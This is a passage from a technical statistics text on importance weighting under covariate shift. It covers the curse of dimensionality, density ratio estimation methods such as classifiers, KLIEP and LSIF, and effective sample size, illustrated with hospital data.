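The number of records needed grows less steeply if the team accepts a larger error. *The curse of dimensionality*, another set of lecture notes, uses as its target the accuracy that 100 records give with one input, a squared error of about 0.025 on the same assumptions. Matching that accuracy takes about six times as many records with three inputs and over 600 times as many with eight.

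The first column shows how fast the requirement grows, but it is not suitable for planning a study, because the true constants depend on the density and on d. An error of 0.01 is also more serious for some densities than for others. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the density averages 1, and a typical error of 0.1 is fairly small. A standard normal density with ten inputs peaks at about 0.0001, so an estimate of zero everywhere would easily meet the target.

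Silverman avoided this problem by using relative error. He asked how many records it takes to estimate a standard normal density at its centre, with a normal kernel and the best bandwidth, so that the mean squared error is below 0.1 times the square of the true value. For this case there is an exact formula. The relative error is

[(1 + h²)^(−d/2) − 1]² + [(h²(h² + 2))^(−d/2) − (1 + h²)^(−d)] / n,

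where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Silverman's figures look more encouraging than the first column, but his standard is a loose one, since a relative squared error of 0.1 is a typical error of about 32%. The centre of a normal density is also an easy place to estimate, because the density is very smooth and records are densest there. If we ask for a typical error of 10% instead, the formula gives about 6 billion records for ten inputs.

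Scott and Wand (1991) found in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* that the required samples can be substantially smaller if one measures absolute error instead of squared error. Very smooth densities also need fewer records. With ten inputs and b = 10, the same arithmetic as in the first column gives 1,000 records instead of 10 million. But a team has no reliable way to check from its data how many derivatives a density has. A kernel that benefits from b above 2 must also take negative values in places, so the estimated density can be negative too.

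### Dividing one estimate by another

The ratio q̂(x)/p̂(x) is affected by errors in both estimates, and errors in the denominator do the most harm. If a neighbourhood contains m source records on average, the actual number varies by about √m from sample to sample, so the relative error of p̂ there is about 1/√m. This error is largest where source records are rare, which is also where the density ratio tends to be high.

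Suppose a team has 10,000 source records and 10,000 target records. In one neighbourhood, the expected counts are 400 source records and 4,000 target records, so the true ratio of target to source is 10. The source count will usually be between 380 and 420, so if the target count is exactly 4,000, the estimated ratio will usually be between about 9.5 and 10.5.

In a second neighbourhood the team should expect 4 source records and 40 target records, so the true ratio is again 10. Suppose the target count is exactly 40. The estimate is then 20 with two source records, 40 with one, and infinite with none. The source count will be two or lower in 24% of samples, and zero in 2%. The errors also do not cancel out over many samples. The average estimate is 13.2 even if we leave out the samples with no source records.

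Changing the bandwidth does not always help. Silverman estimated the density of the lengths of 86 spells of psychiatric treatment, most of them under six months and the longest 737 days. With a bandwidth of 20 days, the estimate was noisy among the long spells. A bandwidth of 60 days still left a slight bump there and made the main peak too wide. Methods that use a wider bandwidth where records are sparse can reduce this problem, but they give the team more choices to make.

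Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, measured the error that results from estimating two densities with kernels and dividing one by the other. They drew 100 source records from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 target records from the same distribution with the mean of the first input moved from 0 to 1. The error rose sharply as they increased the number of inputs from 1 to 20, although the true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½) for any number of inputs. The other inputs have the same distribution in both populations and cancel out of the ratio, but estimating the two densities separately still requires modelling those inputs.

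They also tried the method on nine benchmark data sets with 7 to 21 inputs, creating the covariate shift by oversampling records with high values of one input. With weights from two kernel estimates, the average test error was 7% higher than with no weights, and the error was higher on seven of the nine data sets. Results varied a lot between repetitions, so the individual comparisons are not very reliable. The best method tested that estimates the ratio directly had an average error 5% lower than unweighted training.

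### Lower bounds on adaptation itself

A bad density estimate would not matter much if the team could adapt its model in some other way. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) asked how much data any method would need. In their setting, the learner has m labelled source records and n unlabelled target records. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) defines success as having, with high probability, an error in the target close to that of the best classifier in a given class.

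Ben-David and Urner made assumptions that strongly favour the learner. The same rule assigns labels in both populations, so the only difference between them is covariate shift. The density ratio is bounded. The given class of classifiers is small and includes one that makes no errors in the target population. Even so, they proved that the total number of records, m + n, must grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

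A simple case that satisfies these assumptions shows how fast. Suppose there are N possible kinds of patient, all equally common in the source. A random half have label 0 and the rest have label 1. The target contains only one of these halves, so the density ratio is 2 for the kinds in that half and 0 for the others. The learner chooses between two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect in the target.

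The learner needs to see the same kind of patient in both samples to choose correctly, because a match reveals the target's label and the source labels are almost useless without one. A given source record matches a given target record with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches is mn/N. The learner therefore needs mn to be around N, which takes at least about 2√N records in total.

If a patient's record consists of 20 yes-or-no inputs, the number of possible records, N, is about a million, and 1,024 records from each population give one match on average. With 48 inputs, it takes nearly 17 million from each. The required number doubles with every two additional inputs, which is slower growth than for density estimation but still exponential.

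The records need not all be labelled. With only 20 labelled source records and 20 yes-or-no inputs, a team would need about 52,000 unlabelled target records to expect one match. Ben-David and Urner proved a similar general result, that most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, in which case the number of labels need not exceed what ordinary learning requires. This helps a team that has many charts from the target population, but a small hospital that wants to borrow a model has few patient records, labelled or unlabelled.

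Cortes, Mohri and Medina (2014) describe this result as a worst-case bound, and the example above is an extreme case. Its labels are scattered at random, so one patient's outcome doesn't help predict the outcome of a nearly identical patient. In medicine, it usually does. If outcomes vary smoothly with the inputs, the learner needs matching neighbourhoods rather than exact matches, which makes N much smaller. But the number of neighbourhoods still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

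The example also depends on a misspecified model, since neither "always 0" nor "always 1" fits the source population. So the lower bound does not contradict Storkey's argument that weights are unnecessary when the model is correct. It shows that covariate shift and a bounded ratio are not enough on their own.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) called covariate shift a rather weak assumption. They constructed pairs of tasks that a learner cannot use its training data to tell apart. Reweighting the source records to resemble the target greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other. A team that could not tell which task it faced would need outside knowledge to decide whether to reweight.

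### Structure that makes the problem easier

Some assumptions reduce the number of inputs that must be modelled together. If all the inputs are independent, their joint density is the product of d one-dimensional densities, each of which is easy to estimate. The density ratio is then a product of d one-dimensional ratios. Small errors still accumulate. If 100 ratios have independent errors of about 5% each, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Independence is also implausible for medical records, where many measurements depend on the same disease. Carnegie Mellon University's notes describe a weaker assumption, that the inputs form a network of linked pairs without loops, which lets the team estimate densities of only one or two inputs at a time.

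People more often hope that the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. A hundred measurements might vary in only five independent ways, for instance because a few underlying conditions determine most of them. Statisticians call five the intrinsic dimension and 100 the ambient dimension. If both populations lie on the same smooth surface and the team estimates densities along it, the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, and the earlier arithmetic gives 31,600 records instead of 10⁵².

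But an ordinary density does not exist on such a surface. The Carnegie Mellon notes use points on a circle as an example. A circle has no area, so the density of the points per unit of area is infinite on the circle and zero elsewhere. Cross-validation, the usual method of choosing a bandwidth, would select zero. Density ratios have a similar problem if the target lies on a surface and the source fills the space around it.

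Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) studied this last situation in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*. Their example is one person's handwritten digits within a large collection of images. They assumed that the team has labelled records from both populations, usually many from the source and few from the target, and asked how accurately the team can predict the average outcome at a given target input. They did not estimate densities or density ratios.

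Let the source have ambient dimension D, the target have intrinsic dimension d, and the relation between inputs and average outcome have smoothness b. If the target lies close enough to the surface, the best possible squared error is, apart from constants,

n_eff^(−2b/(2b+d)), where n_eff = n_target + n_source^((2b+d)/(2b+D)).

The effective number n_eff is the number of labelled target records to which the source records are equivalent. Suppose b = 2, the surface has two dimensions and there are 20 inputs. The exponent on n_source is then 6/24, so a million source records are equivalent to about 32 labelled target records. Reaching an error of 0.01 would take 1,000 labelled target records or a trillion source records.

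The low-dimensional target makes labelled target records very valuable, but it does not make source records any more useful, because they are spread over all 20 dimensions and few are near the surface. A hospital with almost no labels of its own therefore still faces the curse of dimensionality. However, the method works where no density ratio exists, and one version of it estimates b and d from the data.

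Real measurements contain noise, so at best they lie near a surface. The formula still applies if their distance from the surface is well below n_eff^(−1/(2b+d)), which is also the best bandwidth for data exactly on the surface. In the example, this threshold is about 0.32 when n_eff is 1,000 and 0.1 when it is a million. With more data the team can use narrower neighbourhoods, so scatter that it could previously ignore begins to affect the rate. The team would have to check from the data whether hospital records lie close enough to a surface for this to help, and noise in each laboratory test is a reason to doubt that they do.

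### Generative models

Image generators produce convincing pictures made up of many thousands of pixel values, after training on far fewer examples than one would expect from the table. This is consistent with the minimax rate, which concerns the hardest densities in a class, because photographs have much structure that those densities lack. But importance weights require accurate density values, and producing good samples is different from estimating those values accurately.

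A kernel density estimate can produce realistic samples even when its density values are badly wrong. Sampling from one with a normal kernel means picking a training record at random and adding normal noise with standard deviation h to each input. With 1,000 training records, 100 independent standard normal inputs and an h of 0.1, every sample is a real record with each input changed by about a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would look realistic. But at a typical training record, the estimated density is too high by a factor of about 10¹¹⁹. At a typical new record, it is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, because even the closest training record is more than 100 times h away. A ratio of two such estimates would be useless.

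Modern generators differ in whether they provide density values. Generative adversarial networks produce samples but no densities. Normalising flows and autoregressive models can compute the exact density of any input under the model, but this may be far from its density in the population. Diffusion models learn to remove noise step by step, so they learn mainly about blurred versions of the population's density.

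A blurred version of a density is easier to estimate than the density itself. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, if the bandwidth h stays fixed as the sample size n grows, a kernel estimate approaches the blurred density at a rate of √(log n / n) in any number of dimensions. The notes recommend accepting such an approximation when there are many inputs, provided it shows where most of the population lies. The number of inputs, d, still affects the constant multiplying this rate, because the bound on the variance is proportional to 1/h^d. With a bandwidth of 0.5, that factor is about 1,000 for ten inputs and 10³⁰ for a hundred.

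Weighting requires an accurate density even where patients are rare, whereas a generator may produce realistic patients after learning only the main regions of the distribution. Suppose a generator trained on the source hospitals never produces patients over 90, who make up 1% of the source. Its samples would look realistic, and a doctor who inspected a few dozen might not notice the omission. But if the team used the generator's density as the denominator of the weighting ratio, patients over 90 would get enormous weights and could dominate training for a new hospital where they are just as rare.

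## Estimating the density ratio directly

Importance weighting needs only the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), not the two densities separately. The ratio can be much simpler than either density, and standard methods estimate it directly from source and target inputs. Most of these methods date from 2007 to 2013, and recent work still builds on them. They need far less data than density estimation when the ratio is simple, but as much in the worst case.

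### When the ratio is simpler than the densities

Suppose two hospitals record the same 48 measurements, which depend on each other in complicated ways. Patients at the second hospital are older, but patients of the same age are alike at both. Each density is then the density of age multiplied by the density of the other 47 measurements at that age. The second factor holds nearly all the complexity, and it cancels because it is the same in both populations:

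w(x) = q(age)/p(age).

A team that knew age was the only difference could estimate this from a few hundred records.

The density ratio is also simpler than the densities when two normal distributions have different means and the same covariance matrix. The quadratic terms in their log densities cancel, so log w(x) is linear in the inputs. With 48 inputs, each density has 48 means and 1,176 variances and covariances, but the log ratio has only 49 coefficients. *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation* (2013) applies the idea to networks of dependent variables, modelling only the links that differ between two networks.

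Estimating the ratio is simpler than estimating both densities only if they are complicated in the same way, so that the complications cancel. If the source inputs are spread evenly, nothing cancels, and the ratio is as complicated as the target density. Little cancels if the new hospital orders different tests and measures them with different equipment. If two normal distributions have different covariance matrices, the log ratio keeps its quadratic terms and has about as many coefficients as either density. The ratio can even be less manageable than the densities. If the source is a standard normal and the target is a zero-mean normal with variance 2, both densities stay below 0.4, but the ratio is exp(x²/4)/√2, which is about 39 at x = 4 and over 5,000 at x = 6.

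Holzmann and Meister (2026) proved in *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* that the density ratio can be estimated even when the densities cannot. They start with two identical populations, so that the ratio is 1 everywhere, and add the same narrow bump to both densities at a point x, which leaves the ratio at 1. If the bump is narrow enough, samples of a given size will not reveal it, so no method can reliably estimate either density at x.

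### Classifying source and target inputs

The most common approach, according to *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The team pools the two samples, labels each input by its origin, and fits a model of the probability c(x) that an input x came from the target. The classifier does not use the outcomes y.

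Near a given x, the pool contains source and target records in the proportion n_source p(x) to n_target q(x). The true probability is therefore

c(x) = n_target q(x) / (n_target q(x) + n_source p(x)).

The odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal (n_target/n_source) w(x), which gives

w(x) = (n_source/n_target) × c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose the pool has 1,000 source and 4,000 target inputs, and c(x), the classifier's probability that an input came from the target, is 0.8 for a certain kind of patient. The odds are 4, and multiplying them by 1,000/4,000 gives a weight of 1, which means such patients are equally common in both populations. c(x) is above 0.5 only because the pool has four times as many target inputs. At c(x) = 0.95, the odds are 19 and the weight is 4.75.

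Logistic regression assumes that the log odds are linear in the inputs. As Holzmann and Meister note, this is equivalent to assuming that log w(x) is linear, a model that Qin studied in 1998. The assumption holds exactly for two normal populations with equal covariance matrices. When log w(x) is not linear, the team has to add squares and products of the inputs, or switch to a more flexible classifier such as a neural network.

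The classifier has to be calibrated, meaning that 80% of the pooled records to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should come from the target. Accuracy is not enough, because the weights depend on the probability itself. With samples of equal size, two kinds of patient whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 should get weights of 9 and 0.11. An overconfident classifier that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 classifies and ranks the patients the same way, but gives them weights of 99 and 0.01. The weight is most sensitive to errors in c(x) near 1. An error of 0.01 changes the weight by about 4% at c(x) = 0.5, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 halves it.

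High accuracy can mean that the classifier has memorised its training records. If the two populations are the same, the best classifier does no better than guessing and the correct weights are all 1, but a large neural network that memorises the pool would identify every source record and give it a weight near zero. Teams can reduce this problem by scoring each record with a classifier that was not trained on it.

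Calibration alone is not enough either, because the classifier also has to separate patients whose weights differ. In the pool of 1,000 and 4,000, a classifier that reports 0.8 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every patient a weight of 1. In general, a calibrated classifier gives a patient the average true weight of all source patients with the same score.

### Kernel mean matching

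Kernel mean matching, introduced by Huang and colleagues in 2007, estimates one weight per source record instead of the function w(x). By the importance-weighting identity, the right weights make the weighted source match the target in mean age, mean blood pressure and the mean of every other function of the inputs. In the age-band example from the first section, matching the shares of young and old patients is enough to determine the weights, 0.5 and 3.

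With more inputs, the team chooses a kernel k(x, x′), a measure of similarity that is near 1 for similar records and near 0 for dissimilar ones. Each kernel corresponds to a long, often infinite, list of functions Φ(x). The method chooses weights βᵢ to minimise

‖ (1/n_source) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_target) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the xᵢ are source inputs and the x′ⱼ are target inputs. The weights must lie between zero and a chosen maximum, and their average must be close to 1. Multiplying out the square leaves only similarities between pairs of records, so the computer never has to evaluate Φ. What remains is a quadratic optimisation problem with one unknown per source record.

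Que and Belkin (2013), in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem*, point out that the method yields no weights for new inputs and is less stable than it could be because it does not penalize erratic weights. The lack of weights for new inputs also makes the kernel's width hard to choose, because the team cannot test the weights on held-out records.

The kernel width matters a lot. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) tried ten widths on the nine benchmark data sets from the previous section and reported three of them. Compared with no weighting, the average test error was 2% lower at a width of 0.3, 20% higher at a width of 1, and the same at 0.01. The result at 0.01 is probably because the kernel is so narrow that no two records count as similar, which reduces the objective to the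 sum of the squared weights. That sum is smallest when all the weights are equal.

### KLIEP

The same 2007 paper introduced the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, which does produce a function r(x) that the team can evaluate anywhere. If r is a good estimate of the ratio, r(x)p(x) should be close to the target density q(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the gap as the target average of log(q(x)/(r(x)p(x))). Only the term log r(x) depends on the estimate, so the method solves

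maximise the target average of log r(x), subject to the source average of r(x) being 1.

The constraint makes r(x)p(x) integrate to 1, as a density must. Without it, scaling up r would always improve the objective. For the two age bands, maximising 0.4 log r(young) + 0.6 log r(old) subject to 0.8 r(young) + 0.2 r(old) = 1 again gives r(young) = 0.5 and r(old) = 3.

In practice, r is a weighted sum of bumps with non-negative coefficients, centred on up to 100 randomly chosen target inputs. The bumps are centred there because the ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to increase the objective, then rescales them to satisfy the constraint. Every local maximum is a global maximum, so this finds the best solution.

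In the 2007 benchmarks, weights from KLIEP gave the lowest average test error, while weights from the classifier gave an average error 6% higher than using no weights. The comparison may be unfair to the classifier, which used the same kind of bumps as KLIEP. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues did not test plain logistic regression, which would have had exactly the right form for the simulation in the previous section, where the true log ratio was linear.

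KLIEP can fail badly with a very flexible model. It uses the source records only to compute the average in its constraint, so a flexible enough function can rise without limit at the sampled target inputs without changing at the source inputs. *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation* (2022) describes how the estimate then turns into a set of spikes, even if the two populations contain the same kinds of inputs.

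In the 2008 journal version, Sugiyama and colleagues proved that KLIEP converges, assuming the true ratio lies between two positive constants. With a fixed set of bumps, the error relative to the best ratio those bumps can represent falls as n^(−1/2). More data does not shrink the gap between that ratio and the true one.

A later version models log r as a linear function of chosen features and divides r by its source average. This removes the constraints and leaves a convex problem, as Liu (2026) explains in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*. The 2013 work on changes in networks used this form.

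### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares importance fitting, or LSIF, which Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama introduced in 2009, minimises the squared error of r. This seems to require knowing w, but the unknown part drops out. Write E_p for a source average and E_q for a target average. Since E_p[w r] = E_q[r],

½ E_p[(r − w)²] = ½ E_p[r²] − E_q[r] + a constant.

Both remaining averages are easy to compute from the two samples. LSIF requires non-negative coefficients and solves a quadratic optimisation problem. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops that requirement and adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which gives a formula for the answer. If r(x) = Σ αₗ φₗ(x), the coefficients are

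α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h,

where H contains the source averages of the products φₗφₖ, h contains the target averages of the φₗ, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The computer only has to solve one set of linear equations.

The drawback of this speed is that r can be negative at some inputs, where the team usually replaces it with zero. The penalty also distorts the largest weights most. For the two age bands, a λ of 0.1 changes the weight of young patients from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and that of old patients from 3 to 0.6/0.3 = 2. The weights of old patients also matter most, because the source has few of them.

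The least-squares loss has since spread well beyond covariate shift. Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study its use in learning from unlabelled data. In their setting, the ratio is how often two items, such as two crops of a photograph, occur as a pair, divided by how often they would by chance.

### Relative ratios

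All these methods struggle where w(x) is very large. In 2013, Yamada and colleagues proposed estimating a tamer function, the relative ratio, which puts a share a of the target into the denominator:

w_a(x) = q(x) / (a q(x) + (1 − a) p(x)) = w(x) / (a w(x) + 1 − a).

The relative density ratio divides the target density q(x) by a mixture of the target and source densities, a q(x) + (1 − a) p(x), where a is between 0 and 1. It cannot exceed 1/a, because the denominator is at least a q(x). With a = 0.1, an ordinary ratio q(x)/p(x) of 3 becomes 2.5 and a ratio of 100 becomes 9.2. Any of the earlier methods can estimate the relative ratio if the source sample is replaced with a mixture of the two samples.

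Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, use a = 0.5, which limits the relative ratio to 2. They compared it with the plain ratio on pairs of one-dimensional normal distributions, fitting a small neural network to 1,000 draws from each. Where the denominator's density was near zero, the plain estimate could be far below the true ratio. They attribute this partly to the network, whose output continues in a straight line beyond the data. The relative ratio is also defined where the source has no inputs.

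But the relative ratio gives weights for a population other than the target. In the age-band example with a = 0.5, the weights are 0.67 and 1.5. After rescaling to average 1, they correspond to a population in which 36% of patients are old, compared with 20% in the source and 60% in the target. The weighted loss is 0.172, below the true target loss of 0.22.

The team can recover the ordinary ratio with w(x) = (1 − a) w_a(x) / (1 − a w_a(x)), but this brings the difficulty back. With a = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.98 converts to a weight of 99 and one of 1.96 to a weight of 49, so an error of about 1% cuts the weight by about half. The classifier has the same problem near c(x) = 1, because c(x) equals a w_a(x) when the target makes up a share a of the pool.

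### A common form for the losses

Most of these methods minimise a loss of the same form. For a convex function g, the Bregman divergence between the true ratio w and an estimate r is

g(w) − g(r) − g′(r)(w − r).

This is the gap at w between g and its tangent line at r. If g is strictly convex, the gap is zero only when r = w. We can average it over the source, drop the term that does not depend on r, and use E_p[w g′(r)] = E_q[g′(r)] to get

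E_p[r g′(r) − g(r)] − E_q[g′(r)].

The unknown w has disappeared, as it did in least squares. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) derive the least-squares and logistic losses this way in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*. The last column of the table shows how much more the loss penalises a 10% error, per source record, when the true ratio is 100 than when it is 1.

| Method | g(r) | Loss | Penalty at a ratio of 100, relative to 1 |
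|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF, uLSIF | (r − 1)²/2 | ½ E_p[r²] − E_q[r] | 10,000 |
| KLIEP (plus its constraint) | r log r − r | E_p[r] − E_q[log r] | 100 |
| Hellinger loss | −√r | ½ E_p[√r] + ½ E_q[1/√r] | 10 |
| Classifier, equal samples | r log r − (1 + r) log(1 + r) | E_p[log(1 + r)] − E_q[log(r/(1 + r))] | 2 |

Every loss in the table leads to the true ratio given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but with limited data the losses differ in which errors they penalise most. Least squares penalises errors most heavily in the largest ratios, where source records are scarce and the estimate is noisy. The classifier's loss is steadier, but it barely penalises an error in a weight of 100, even though that error affects the weighted average 100 times as much as the same percentage error in a weight of 1.

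The Hellinger loss is a more recent choice. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, minimise it with boosted trees. Each tree in turn divides the inputs into regions and adjusts log r in each region. Suppose a region contains 30% of the target inputs and 10% of the source inputs. The first tree, at full step size, sets log r there to 2 × (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 1, so the estimated ratio is 2.72. A second tree with the same region adds 0.0985, which raises the ratio to 3.00. Boosted trees suit tables of mixed medical measurements, where it's hard to choose a sensible kernel.

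The old losses are also used in other fields. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) uses them to estimate treatment effects, and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) uses them to train language models on human preferences.

### Choosing settings without labels

Every method has settings to choose, such as the kernel width or the number of trees. A team can't choose them by comparing the accuracy of the final predictions on the target population, because it has no target labels. Ordinary cross-validation on the source data measures accuracy in the source population instead. Weighted cross-validation would correct this, but as Sugiyama and colleagues point out, it needs the weights to be fixed already, so it can't help choose them.

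The losses in the table avoid this circularity because they are averages over inputs, so the team can fit r on part of the inputs and compute the loss on the rest. KLIEP's original procedure splits only the target inputs, which suits a team with few source records and many target records. A small hospital that wants to borrow a model instead has many source records and few target records.

Liu and Guo proved that, with high probability, the excess loss of a candidate chosen by this kind of selection is at most 5/3 times the best candidate's excess loss, plus a term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of held-out inputs. Que and Belkin instead check whether the weighted source averages of a set of test functions match their target averages.

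A small loss when fitting the density ratio does not guarantee good weights for a particular prediction model. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error in the estimated target loss into sampling error and a bias of E_p[(w − r)ℓ], where p is the source distribution, w is the estimated ratio, r is the true ratio and ℓ is the prediction model's loss. Collecting more labelled source records reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

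Some methods train a neural network to output weights that must average 1 over the source, and they can also require the weighted source to match chosen averages from the target. The second requirement catches mistakes that the first misses. In the age-band example, weights of 0.6 and 2.6 average exactly 1 but give a target loss of 0.204 instead of 0.22. Comparing ages reveals the mistake, because the weighted source has 52% old patients while the target's charts show 60%.

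### How the error depends on the number of inputs

Direct estimation does not remove the curse of dimensionality. Holzmann and Meister fit a polynomial to the ratio in a neighbourhood of each x, using a local version of the least-squares loss. If the ratio has smoothness b and there are d inputs, the squared error falls as

min(n_source, n_target)^(−2b/(2b+d)),

and no method can improve on this rate over the whole class of such ratios. The exponent is the one for density estimation, because the class includes the case of an evenly spread source, where the ratio is the target density. With b = 2, ten inputs and all constants set to one, a squared error of 0.01 again takes 10 million records, now from each population. The smaller sample sets the rate, so a million source records don't make up for a target sample of 2,000.

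Now b is the smoothness of the ratio alone. Suppose the densities have smoothness 1 and the ratio has smoothness 4. With ten inputs and the same conventions, a squared error of 0.01 takes 10¹² records for a density and about 31,600 for the ratio. A team rarely knows how smooth its ratio is, so it can't tell in advance how many fewer records it will need. The reduction can be larger still if the ratio depends on only a few inputs or combinations of them and the team can find out which.

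The simplest version of Holzmann and Meister's method fits a constant instead of a polynomial, which makes it the quotient of two kernel density estimates with the same bandwidth. Equal bandwidths blur both densities equally, so the blurring cancels if the populations are the same. Sugiyama and colleagues chose the two bandwidths separately in their 2007 comparison, which may explain part of the error in the kernel quotients described in the previous section.

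Liu and Guo obtained the same exponent for boosted trees, apart from logarithmic factors, but smoothness above 1 does not improve their rate. With ten inputs and a smoothness of 1, the rate is n^(−1/6), so an error of 0.01 requires 10¹² records. They also assume that every new tree closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to a reference tree.

Some error bounds do not include d explicitly. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate of the relative ratio has a squared error of order n^(−2θ/(2θ+1)), where θ ≥ ½ measures how smooth the relative ratio is with respect to the chosen kernel. The number of inputs still matters because it affects how smooth the ratio must be. For a widely used family of kernels, a function needs more than d/2 derivatives to meet the minimum requirement, which means more than five for ten inputs. At θ = ½ the rate is n^(−1/2), which Holzmann and Meister's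 formula also gives when b = d/2.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Older theory usually assumed that the density ratio has an upper limit, which fails even in simple cases. In an example from Xu, Yu and Huang, the source density is e^(−x) and the target density is x e^(−x) for positive x, so the ratio is x, which has no upper limit. They proved that neural networks trained with the least-squares or logistic loss can still reach nearly the best possible convergence rates, provided large ratios are exponentially rare in the source.

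Liu and Guo make a similar assumption, both for the ratio in the source and for its reciprocal in the target. This excludes the ordinary case where the source is a standard normal and the target is the same distribution with its mean moved to 1. The ratio is then exp(x − ½), which is large too often to satisfy the assumption. Logistic regression can represent this ratio exactly, so the exclusion is a limit of the proof and does not show that estimation fails.

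Liu and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the source average of w(x)^k is finite for some k above 2. They estimate the relative ratio, cap it, and convert the result back to an ordinary ratio. The cap rises with the sample size, so that it eventually admits any weight. For the converted ratio, their bound on the squared error falls as

n^(−(1 − 4/k) × 2θ/(2θ+1)).

The conversion weakens the bound through the factor 1 − 4/k, which is zero at k = 4, so the bound shrinks with more data only if the condition holds for some k above 4. This requirement can exclude shifts that look mild. Suppose a single input runs from 0 to 1, the target is spread evenly, and the source density is proportional to x^(1/3), so source records are sparse near zero. The ratio is only 7.5 at x = 0.001, but the average of w(x)⁴ is infinite. When the populations are further apart, the samples may hardly overlap.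 Liu, following earlier work, calls this the "density chasm".

Estimating the weights also takes much more data than fitting the prediction model that uses them. Liu and colleagues require at least n^(1 + 1/(2θ)) unlabelled inputs from each population, where n is the number of labelled records, for their weighted regression to learn at nearly the best possible rate however smooth the regression function is. They require this even when every average of w(x)^k is finite. With n = 1,000 and constants set to one, that is about 31,600 inputs from each population at θ = 1 and a million at θ = ½. They argue that unlabelled data are usually cheap, as with text from the web, but a hospital can't collect patient records that way.

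## Overlap between populations and the effective sample size

When the source and target populations overlap poorly, inputs that are common in the target are rare in the source. An importance-weighted average then depends mostly on the few source records that resemble the target, so it is noisier than an average over the same number of target records. This noise is separate from error in the weights and remains even when every weight is exact, so estimating the weights better does not reduce it.

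### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The formula for the effective sample size n_eff comes from comparing the variance of a weighted average with that of an ordinary average. Suppose the losses are independent and have the same mean and variance σ². Their weighted average Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ then has variance σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while an ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when m = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², which is n_eff.

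The weights average 1 over the source population, so with many records

n_eff ≈ n / E_p[w²].

The denominator is the second moment of the weights. It equals 1 plus the variance of the weights, so it is 1 when the two populations have the same input distribution. In the age-band example from the first section, 80% of source patients have a weight of 0.5 and 20% have a weight of 3. The second moment is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, so 10,000 source records have an effective sample size of 5,000 target records. In the two-group example used for conditional Group DRO, the second moment is about 2.8 in each group, so each group's effective sample size is 36% of its number of records.

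The formula is only a rule of thumb, because losses rarely have the same variance everywhere. If old patients' losses have four times the variance of young patients' losses, the 10,000 records in the age-band example are worth about 3,800 target records. Only a team that uses the weights loses this precision. A correctly specified model fitted without them, as Storkey recommends, still learns from all 10,000 records.

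### Small shifts in many inputs

Suppose the source inputs are d independent standard normal variables, and in the target population the mean of each one is higher by 0.5. This is a modest shift, half a standard deviation per input. The weight is a product of one factor per input, exp(0.5xⱼ − 0.125), and the average square of each factor is exp(0.25). The second moment is therefore

E_p[w²] = exp(0.25d).

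For ten inputs, the second moment of the weights is about 12, so 10,000 source records give an effective sample size of about 820. This falls to about 67 with 20 inputs and 6 with 30. With 100 inputs, the second moment is 7 × 10¹⁰ and the weighted estimate is useless. All but one in 10,000 source records then fall in a region that contains only 10% of the target population, so a sample of 10,000 gives the team almost no information about the other 90%.

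The team might not notice from its own weights how bad this is. The sample formula for n_eff can never give less than 1, and the records with the largest weights are usually missing from the sample. With 100 inputs, the formula would typically give a few effective records, when the second moment implies about 10⁻⁷.

The number of measurements that differ between two hospitals is a poor guide to their overlap, which depends more on the size of the shift and on how the inputs are correlated. If only one of the 100 inputs shifts by 0.5, the second moment is exp(0.25), or 1.28, the same as if all 100 shift by 0.05. Now suppose each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, as might happen if they all partly reflect how ill a patient is. If every mean rises by 0.5, the second moment is only 1.6, because a sicker population explains the whole shift and the source already contains sicker patients.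 If half the means rise by 0.5 and the other half fall by 0.5, the second moment is exp(50), because very few source patients show that pattern.

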